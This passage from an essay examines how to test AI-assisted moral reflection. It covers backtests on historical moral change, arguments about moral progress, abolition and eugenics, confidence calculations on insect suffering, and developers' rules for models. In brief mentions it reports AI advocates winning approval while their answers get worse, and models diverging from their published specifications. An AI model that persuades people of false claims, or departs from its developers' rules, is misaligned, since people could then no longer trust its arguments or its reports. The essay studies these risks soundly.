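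There may be too few independent changes in moral opinion to test a method well. The rule "Extend rights to whoever lacks them" gives today's answer on slavery, votes for women and racial segregation, so a method could pass all three tests by applying that rule alone. The same rule would give rights to both pigs and human embryos, and many people who would welcome one result would reject the other.

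The second step is especially hard for AI. A current model was trained on texts that describe abolition and how the dispute ended, and instructing it to answer as if the year were 1780 doesn't remove the effect of that training.

### Models trained on old text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the first large framework for studying moral change with language models. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th century to the 21st, including books, laws and newspapers. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of the Llama 3 model on that century's text. Each of the 18 resulting models stands in for people of its century.

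The researchers measured each model's values with 5,104 questions, which they grouped into 19 dimensions, so that a list of 19 numbers describes each model. They then set three challenges for methods of training an AI system on human preferences:

- *Follow*: keep the system's values close to those of the current century as the centuries pass.
- *Predict*: given the preferences of the centuries so far, bring the system's values close to those of later centuries.
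- *Coevolve*: do well when people also learn from the system, so that it could hold their values in place.

In the second challenge, a method can either copy the latest preferences or extend the recent trend. If support for an answer rose from 40% to 50% over a century, for example, a straight-line trend would put it at 60% a century later. Extending the trend helped with one training technique but not with another, and a method that only copied the latest preferences got the best score, 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that their models had a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

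Part of the problem may be that every model began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the 13th-century model had been trained on text about the abolition of slavery.

Researchers have since trained models from scratch on old text alone. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several, with cutoff dates from 1875 to 1930. It measures the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. The basic version of the 1913 model, TypewriterLM, needed 1.24 bits for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text. We would expect a gap like this if the model had not seen the later text, but a gap of this size doesn't rule out a few stray modern documents in its training data.

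The models in the comparison are small, with at most 13 billion parameters. If a model that small failed to identify what was wrong with slavery, we couldn't easily tell whether the method or the model's weak reasoning was to blame. Designers can't yet run the test on a strong model that hasn't already learned the answer.

Models trained on historical text can reproduce the prejudices of their period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given a phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the larger one invented population statistics that contradicted each other. This was a single prompt, chosen to bring up the topic, and a neutral prompt produced an ordinary birth notice. A backtest needs models with these prejudices, because training on sanitised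 text would make the test easier.

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that researchers build models trained on older text partly to see whether they can anticipate later ideas and social changes. Its own experiment instead measured how talking to such a model affects modern people. Participants who talked to a model trained on text from before 1930 were less inclined than those who talked to a modern model to think that people in the past were more moral than people today.

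### The test rewards agreeing with us

Even a perfect period model would not solve the main problem, which is that we score the test by today's values. A method earns points for agreeing with us, whether or not we are right. If a backtest has 20 yes-or-no questions and today's view is mistaken on two of them, a method that answers all 20 correctly will score 18.

| Method | Score on the test | Questions it gets right | Right where today's view is wrong |
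|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the truth | 18 out of 20 | 20 | 2 out of 2 |
| Always predicts today's view | 20 out of 20 | 18 | 0 out of 2 |

The designer would choose the second method, which fails on exactly the questions a long reflection is meant to reopen.

ProgressGym has a more severe form of the same problem. It says it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but its "measure of progress" is closeness to the moral views of later centuries. If a cruel idea had become more popular from one century to the next, a model would have scored better by predicting that change.

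People in every field judge its past by present standards. Chemists assess medieval theories using the modern periodic table, and nobody thinks this makes chemistry circular. But chemists have also tested the table by using it to predict elements that they later found. The corresponding test for our moral views would be whether future people agree with them, and those people might be wrong too.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, takes the worry less seriously. Someone born in imperial China might have seen the point of foot-binding and felt as sure of it as we are that it was a bizarre torture. Sauer thinks this gives us no more reason to doubt ourselves than the possibility that we are brains in vats does. If that is right, a backtest on foot-binding has a sound answer key. The designer still needs a reason to expect a method that works on foot-binding to work on questions where we are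 unsure. Weinberg and colleagues raised this problem about any partial answer key.

### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

We could trust today's values more if moral opinion had been moving towards the truth. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that it has. He defines "liberal" values as treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is illegal in every country.

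Huemer argues as follows:

1. Opinion has moved in a liberal direction on war, torture, slavery, empire and votes for women, over centuries and in nearly every country.
2. Genes can't explain this, because it happened too fast. American racists did not start having fewer children in the 1960s.
3. "Culture" doesn't explain it either, since the puzzle is why so many cultures changed in the same way.
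4. If each change had its own economic or political cause, it would be a coincidence that they all fit one moral outlook.
5. If liberal values are correct and people can gradually recognise moral truths, this is the pattern we should expect.

In Huemer's account, moral opinion can improve in steps, without anyone seeing the whole truth at once. A few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but thought atheists should not be tolerated at all. Once people had accepted his position, it was easier to extend toleration further. Huemer also expects reformers to win more often than not, because they tend to be more rational than their opponents and to hold influential positions.

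Rival explanations, such as one based on wealth, don't need moral truth. Most people gain from rules against arbitrary killing, torture and arrest, so as ordinary people become richer and better educated, more of those who would benefit can demand such rules. This single cause could produce all the changes together, which undermines the fourth step. Huemer points out that aristocrats were rich and secure yet far from liberal, but aristocrats also gained from inequality. Wealth better explains why people demanded rights for themselves than why some campaigned for strangers overseas.

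Changes in who held power explain some of the rest. Industrial growth in Britain gave money and political influence to people who owned no plantations and had little reason to protect those who did. Huemer thinks Britain gave up its empire because the British had a conscience, but Britain was also close to bankruptcy after the Second World War.

Imitation is the most damaging rival explanation because it reduces the amount of evidence. Huemer charts the abolition of slavery in 49 countries, but those countries may not have reached the same conclusion independently. According to the historian Christopher Brown, whose views 80,000 Hours summarises, lasting and successful advocacy against slavery began only once, in 18th-century Britain, and spread from there. If so, the number of independent pieces of evidence may be closer to one than to 49. Brown takes the lack of independent movements as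 a sign that abolition was not inevitable.

A realist can answer that modern science also spread from one region, which doesn't make it less likely to be true. But people who adopted modern medicine could see whether patients recovered. Countries that abolished slavery had no comparable test of whether it was wrong, and some did so under pressure from the British navy.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, concludes that the history fits antirealism better than realism. Even if we accept only the milder conclusion that wealth, power and imitation explain much of the trend, the trend is too weak as evidence to show that today's values are right. It doesn't show that they are mistaken either. Someone who thinks that what is right depends on what people would want if they had more security and information may find wealth's role in the trend encouraging.

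### What changed opinion about slavery

John Newton, who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 18th century. He was devout and, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, had no moral scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. A backtest of a method checks whether Newton could have used it to learn earlier that the trade was wrong.

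British opinion on slavery changed quickly once it began to shift. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the antislavery campaign to a group that came together in the late 1780s, in circumstances created by the American Revolution. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts that within a few years, local societies were flooding Parliament with petitions and people of all classes were refusing to buy sugar grown by enslaved workers. A backlash against the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, soon after tens of thousands of enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica.

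In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that thinking and debating were not enough for people to find out that slavery was wrong. Abolitionists appealed to the golden rule, and defenders of slavery replied that it was compatible with social ranks. When abolitionists condemned the beating of slaves, defenders pointed out that parents beat their children. Each side could make its beliefs fit together, as reflective equilibrium requires.

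People's actions provided evidence that the arguments lacked. Slaveholders in the American South claimed that enslaved people were happier than factory workers in the North. But enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not go south to be enslaved. Enslaved people who stayed broke tools, left plantations without permission and wrote about what they had suffered. Petitions were also evidence. Anderson thinks moral principles are ones that everyone could accept together, so one person's complaint about slavery shows little, but organised protest by hundreds of thousands is strong evidence against it.

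Most workers in the world then laboured under some form of compulsion, such as serfdom or debt, and many people believed that production would collapse without it. The experience of free labour answered this practical objection. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had supported in their abstract arguments.

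Argument, petitions, rebellion and economic change overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Anderson also draws general lessons from a single moral change, and others may have come about differently. Still, the history suggests changing how the backtest is scored. A method limited to the arguments of 1780 has no evidence of how emancipation would turn out. If its answer was that Britain should try free labour on some estates and ask the workers which arrangement they preferred, it should get some credit, even though a simple comparison with today's view would give it none.

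### Judging a change by the bias it corrected

Anderson suggests judging a moral change by how it came about. Powerful people tend to mistake what benefits them for what is right, and they can ignore anyone who disagrees. Medical researchers reduce wishful thinking by keeping doctors and patients from knowing which patients received the real drug. Anderson thinks protest and resistance can have a similar effect in ethics by forcing the powerful to hear from the people who are harmed. We should have more confidence in conclusions people reach after such a correction, though Anderson adds that this "doesn't mean that they're necessarily true".

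Even well-meaning thinkers need correcting. The Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, wanted women to have equal rights immediately because their rights were being violated. He agreed that slavery also violated rights, but proposed to free people so gradually that most of those born into slavery in his day would have waited decades. Someone checking his views for consistency could have caught this without already knowing the right answer, by asking why one violation had to stop at once and the other could continue.

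A designer can turn Anderson's proposal into questions about any change of opinion:

1. Who gained from the old view, and who gained from the new one?
2. Did the people who bore the costs take part, or did others speak for them?
3. Could they refuse or protest in a way that others had to notice?
4. Did anyone try the new arrangement and let those living under it judge the results?

The abolition of slavery does well on these questions, though the 1833 law does only moderately well. It paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation, gave the freed people nothing, and made most of them keep working for their former owners for several years.

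### Eugenics

Designers should also try the questions on a reform that once seemed enlightened. Francis Galton coined the word *eugenics* in 1883 for the project of improving humanity by influencing who has children. By the 1920s, leading scientists, doctors and social reformers supported eugenics, and American universities taught it. Indiana passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about 30 other states followed. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

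Eugenics is a problem for Huemer's account of how reform works. Its advocates were educated, influential and convinced that they were more rational than their opponents, qualities Huemer expects to push opinion towards the truth. Huemer can reply that the liberal trend later resumed, but that took decades. A method that extrapolated from the trend in opinion between 1890 and 1925 would have recommended more sterilisation.

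Checking facts would have helped, because eugenicists greatly exaggerated how simply traits such as intelligence are inherited, and some geneticists were saying so by the mid-1920s. But someone with accurate beliefs about genetics could still have thought it acceptable for the state to sterilise people for the good of future generations.

Someone could have asked Anderson's questions in 1927, and the answers would have been a clear warning. Professionals and legislators were making rules for people who were much poorer than themselves, were often confined in institutions, and had almost no way to object. Buck's lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses on her behalf.

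### How far the criterion escapes the circle

The criterion gives the right warning about eugenics without assuming that eugenics was wrong. Part of it also has support from outside ethics. We know from questions whose answers can be checked that money distorts judgement, so we can distrust people who profit from their conclusions without relying on a moral premise, as Sherman argued about slaveholders.

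Other parts need moral premises. Sauer criticises the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi for defining progress as a process of learning to solve problems, whatever the result. The officials at the Wannsee Conference, who planned the murder of Europe's Jews, were also learning from experience to solve what they saw as a problem. We can use Anderson's criterion to condemn the conference because its victims had no say, but only if we assume that their say mattered, which the officials denied.

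The criterion also treats interests unequally. Enslaved people stood to gain from abolition just as slaveholders stood to lose, and each group rejected the arrangement the other preferred. Anderson can answer that everyone had already heard the slaveholders, so listening to the enslaved added the missing evidence. That is a good reason to hear both sides, but people must still judge whose complaint is stronger. They can't judge this by how large or determined each group is, since reactionary movements can be both.

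People may also disagree about which biases need correcting. Eugenicists thought they were overcoming sentimentality and religious prejudice, and claimed to speak for future generations. A long reflection would also have to make decisions for future generations, who cannot speak for themselves, and decide how to treat pigs. A pig's struggle to get out of a laboratory is evidence that it objects to being there, but someone who thinks its objections count for nothing can accept that evidence and continue the experiments.

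## Deciding how far to rely on the result

A regulator deciding how cricket farms may kill their insects has to act without proof of how much a cricket's pain matters. They can still work out how much a winning argument should change their mind, and which decisions the resulting confidence would justify.

### The sum for insect suffering

Once researchers have taken over the factual parts of the question, a claim about moral weight remains. Suppose "insect suffering should count substantially" means that a cricket's pain matters as much as equally intense human pain, and the only alternative is that it matters a hundredth as much. The regulator starts 30% confident in the claim. A panel then hears the arguments and accepts the claim.

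Suppose arguments for claims like this one win 60% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false. Treating the panel as a filter with two rates gives

odds after a win = (30 ÷ 70) × (60 ÷ 50) = 36 ÷ 70

which is a confidence of about 34%. If the panel had rejected the claim, the second fraction would have been 40 ÷ 50, and confidence would have fallen to about 26%. A regulator who moves up after a win must therefore be willing to move down after a loss.

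Nobody has measured those two rates for moral claims, and their ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.8 to 3. The ratio was 2.3 for judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates and below 0.8 for judges given Jiang and colleagues' hardest exam questions. After the argument wins, the regulator's confidence should fall to about 26% if the ratio is 0.8, or rise to about 56% if it is 3.

The midpoint of that range, 41%, is probably too high as a single estimate. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: true claims win 48% of the time and false ones 60%, or 60% and 50%, or 60% and 20%. On average, true claims then win 56% of the time and false ones 43%, which puts the regulator at about 36%. This is below the midpoint because a process that lets more false claims through produces more wins, so a win is a sign of a lax process.

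The 30% is the regulator's starting point. With a ratio of 1.2, a farmer who starts at 10% ends at 12%, and a campaigner who starts at 70% ends at 74%. The organisers of a reflection should therefore publish their estimate of the ratio, so that readers who haven't already taken the same arguments into account can apply it to their own starting points.

### Which tests narrow the range

The table shows how various findings would change the regulator's range.

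| What the designers find | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the argument won | 0.8 to 3 | 26% to 56% |
| The opposite case wins just as often with similar panels | About 1 | About 30% |
| Chance settles 40% of verdicts | 0.87 to 1.75 | 27% to 43% |
| The verdict is consistent and survives new objections | 0.8 to 3 | 26% to 56% |
| A second panel, with independent errors, also accepts the claim | 0.64 to 9 | 22% to 79% |
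| The process scored 2 to 3 on known answers, and there is good reason to expect the same here | 2 to 3 | 46% to 56% |

Several of these tests are more informative when the process fails than when it passes. If reruns show that the order of the arguments often decides the verdict, the top of the range comes down, but a verdict that stays the same in every order leaves the range unchanged, because all the runs may share a mistake. Likewise, a tie in the two-sided persuasion test brings the ratio close to 1, while a gap may reflect only the opinions the audience already held.

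If a second panel agrees, the range widens, because extra votes strengthen whichever side already has the advantage, as in Condorcet's juries. Adding panels helps only when we know whether the ratio is above or below 1.

A good record on questions with known answers could settle that, provided the designers can explain why it should carry over to questions about moral weight. Without that explanation, they can't use the last row of the table. Backtesting on past changes in moral opinion doesn't provide it, because a backtest rewards agreement with today's views.

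Checking factual premises also improves the ratio and takes less work. Suppose a fifth of the wins for false claims depend on a factual error that researchers could catch, and none of the wins for true claims do. Removing those wins lowers the false claims' win rate from 50% to 40%. The ratio then rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the regulator ends up 39% confident in the claim.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

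The regulator may not need a narrower range. On the earlier figures, the quicker method of slaughter spares 1,000 human-equivalent minutes if the claim about moral weight is true and 10 if it is false, and it is worth its cost at 100. If p is the regulator's confidence in the claim, the expected benefit is

1,000 × p + 10 × (1 − p)

which passes 100 when p is about 9%. The whole range is above 9%, and so was the regulator's starting point, so the panel's verdict makes no difference to this decision.

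Now suppose someone proposes to wipe out a wild insect species because its members suffer so much. They would use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a population. In general, acting makes sense when

confidence > harm of wrongly acting ÷ (harm of wrongly acting + harm of wrongly waiting)

If wiping out the species by mistake would be nine times as bad as leaving it alone by mistake, the regulator needs 90% confidence to wipe it out. Even the top of the range is far below that. A long ban on new cricket farms might need only 40%, which is inside the range, so further tests are worth paying for when deciding on the ban.

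Irreversible steps usually need more confidence because someone who waits can still take them later. The case for accepting reversible conclusions on weaker evidence is that people learn from trying them. In Elizabeth Anderson's history of emancipation, for example, people learned from the experience of free labour what they had not been able to settle by argument.

Reversible decisions can become permanent. Farmers who have bought new equipment will oppose going back to the old method, and officials rarely abolish their own departments. Persuasion can also make a decision permanent by changing the minds of the people who would have reversed it. If a reflection convinces everyone that insects don't matter, nobody will want to reopen the question. Organisers could guard against this by giving each reversible measure an expiry date and keeping a group of people who haven't heard the arguments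 to review the decision later.

### Waiting

Delay makes sense when someone can say what they expect to learn. If results from an experiment with painkillers are due in two years, a regulator might reasonably postpone a decision that depends on them. The hope that AI systems will get better at philosophy is a weaker reason to delay, because the same systems may improve even more at persuasion.

Delay also has a drawback. While the regulator waits, farms go on killing crickets by the slower method, as they would if it had rejected the claim.

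A less obvious danger is that supporters of a claim can keep bringing it back until it wins. Suppose each panel accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and supporters can try up to ten times, each time with a new panel whose errors are independent of the others'. A true claim will almost certainly win at least once, but so will 89% of false ones. The ratio of the true claims' success rate to the false claims' falls from 3 to about 1.1, so a win reported without the earlier losses is almost no evidence that the claim is true. Anyone who postpones a decision should keep a public record of every vote, including losses.

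### Dividing the decision among moral views

Organisers could give several views a share of the decision instead of acting on whichever view wins. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested a *moral parliament*, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to people's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A simpler version divides a budget in the same proportions.

Dividing a budget in proportion to confidence in each view makes persuasion less dangerous, because an advocate who shifts opinion slightly gains only a little. If confidence in a view rises from 49% to 51%, that view gets the whole budget under a winner-takes-all rule but gains only 2% of the budget under a proportional one.

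If competing views each get a share of influence over a decision, somebody has to decide which views to include and which ones count as separate. If the shares were equal, supporters of one view could gain influence by presenting it as ten. Making shares proportional to people's confidence in each view prevents this only if people split their confidence in the original view among the ten versions, rather than giving them more in total. Some decisions also can't be divided, such as whether to let a species go extinct.

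Multiplying each view's stakes by our confidence in it, as the regulator did with the crickets, can also let views that claim enormous stakes dominate a decision even when hardly anyone believes them. Suppose a persuader convinces the regulator that there is a 1% chance that a cricket's pain matters ten times as much as a human's. That possibility alone adds 100 expected minutes, enough to justify the new method. A parliament reduces this effect because delegates have a fixed number of votes, but its decisions then depend on bargaining rules that are also open to moral dispute.

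### Separate groups and weaker persuaders

Organisers can keep some groups apart so that one group's mistake doesn't spread to the others. If the groups reach different verdicts, the disagreement is a warning that a single large assembly might never have produced. But a group may never hear an important fact or objection that another group found. A reasonable compromise is for groups to record their verdicts separately, exchange written arguments, and then vote again in private, so that anyone can see what the exchange changed.

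Separating the groups does little if they all consult the same AI system. Using different systems helps only somewhat, because their errors overlap. At least one group should therefore work without AI, even though it will be slower and may miss good arguments.

Organisers could limit how far AI advocates optimise their arguments to persuade. They could bar advocates from testing many versions of an argument and keeping the most persuasive, or from tailoring arguments to a listener's personality. They could also give both sides the same number of words. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, approval could rise while answers got worse, which supports such limits.

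Skilful advocacy can help the truth, which is the argument against strict limits. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate when an opponent could answer, and an unpopular true view may need a good advocate before anyone considers it. Organisers also can't ask for an AI system with no influence at all. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that a system trained to leave people's beliefs unchanged would lie to stop them changing their minds. It seems better to allow optimisation only when both sides get equal help, and to stop it when accuracy on questions with known answers begins to fall.

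### Objections to the long reflection itself

All these choices assume that someone should hold a long reflection. One objection is that the part of the universe we can reach shrinks while we wait. Ord estimates that expansion puts about one part in five billion of it beyond us each year, so even a million years of reflection would lose only about 0.02%. The risk of catastrophe in the meantime is more serious. If something has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying civilisation, the chance that it does so during a 1,000-year reflection is almost 10%. To keep the risk that low for a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in ten million.

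The reflection also has drawbacks for the people who live during it. They might have to do without technologies that would cure diseases or extend their lives, because using them could lock in a future nobody has yet agreed to. Ord's existential security reduces the risk of catastrophe but doesn't compensate these people. Supporters can reply that a reflection needs to postpone only irreversible steps, so medicine and most other progress can continue. This works only if people can tell in advance which steps are irreversible.

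Another objection is that someone would need the power to stop impatient groups from settling other star systems early. Robin Hanson worries about the global authority this would require. It could become oppressive, or decay with no rival to replace it. The people who chose the questions, participants and AI advisers would also have great influence over the conclusions. Splitting these jobs among different bodies would help, but each would still have reasons to prefer conclusions that preserved its position.

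It is also unclear how a reflection would end. If every argument attracts three replies, and each reply three more, ten rounds produce nearly 90,000 arguments and fifteen produce more than 21 million. Nobody could read them all, so people or AI systems would have to choose which to follow, and that choice could decide the outcome. The authorities might prefer never to finish it, since their powers would end with the reflection.

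A stopping rule fixed in advance would help. Organisers could multiply the likelihood ratios of successive independent votes, including losses, and accept a claim when the product reaches 20. That would raise the regulator's confidence in the claim from 30% to about 90%. A false claim would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the reflection lasts, but this limit is guaranteed only if the organisers are right about how often true and false claims win. If those rates are 60% and 50%, a claim would need 17 wins to reach 20 even if it never lost.

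Perhaps people don't need to agree in the end. In an interview with Wei Dai, Forethought asks whether a good future requires philosophical convergence or only well-designed institutions. Communities with different values could live by different rules and trade with one another. This might work well for disagreements about how to live one's own life, but it works less well for cricket farming, because a community that farms crickets imposes its view on animals that cannot leave.

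### What developers and the US government have laid down

AI companies and governments already have to decide how models should respond to moral questions whose answers nobody can check. Their rules differ in what they require of a model beyond factual accuracy.

In January 2026, Anthropic rewrote its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how the model should think and behave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of rules. Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as open factual ones, to hold calibrated uncertainty across moral views, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. The constitution leaves open whether ethics is objective, culturally contingent or confused.

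This is the most ambitious of the three approaches, because it treats ethics as something one can investigate. But without known answers, nobody can confirm that Claude's moral uncertainty is calibrated. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it inquires into ethics, but as a safeguard, Anthropic wants it to normally act in conventional ways and to treat serious conflict with values most people share as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This protects people from a clever argument for something terrible, but it could also delay action on a correct argument that most people don't yet accept.

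On political and social questions where informed people disagree because of their values, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer an opinion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on leaving conclusions to the user. Under the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the company's public rules for model behaviour, a model would generally take no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, but would state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It would present the strongest arguments for each position and give each attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and the evidence for it. When no evidence can settle a question, the model would have only acceptance to go by, so a model following that rule in 1780 would have given a great deal of attention to slavery's defenders.

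OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

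The revision also bears on idealised-attitude views. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wants the model to consider how a person might respond to relevant information or more time to think. But the model must not treat its prediction of a person's decision as one they have already made, or privately settle "what future society should choose". Carlsmith gives idealised selves a similar role. OpenAI's rule leaves people in charge of their reflection, but they can still be persuaded of something false.

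The July 2025 US order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) applies to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires models to be "truth-seeking", which means they must answer factual prompts truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

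The order therefore requires truth about facts and neutrality or openness about values. But someone has to decide which judgements are ideological. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, which supporters of those policies would dispute. It also criticises a model for asserting that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The October 2025 Model Spec gives the same verdict on almost the same example. Neither text is neutral where its writers think the moral answer is obvious. Nearly everyone agrees about such cases, but that agreement is little help in deciding questions about crickets.

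| Text | What it asks for where no check exists | How a model might answer on cricket pain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Calibrated uncertainty across moral views, with widely shared values as a brake on action | Weigh the arguments and say how uncertain the matter is |
| Model Spec, October 2026 | Truthfulness about the model's own knowledge and uncertainty, with the choice left to people | Set out the considerations objectively, and take a side if asked |
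| US order, July 2025 | No hidden ideological judgement | Report the evidence on sentience, and make any built-in view of moral weight visible |

Stray proposes a more measurable standard for controversial topics. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective, and a good answer gets as much approval as possible, equally from both sides. An answer that 70% of farmers and 70% of animal campaigners approve would beat one that 90% of farmers and 50% of campaigners approve. Researchers can test this with a survey, but the result measures whether people feel fairly represented, not whether either side is right.

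A model may also fail to follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behaviour and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec. Organisers who rely on a model to be even-handed about insects should therefore run the two-sided test on that model themselves and repeat it whenever the developer releases a new version.
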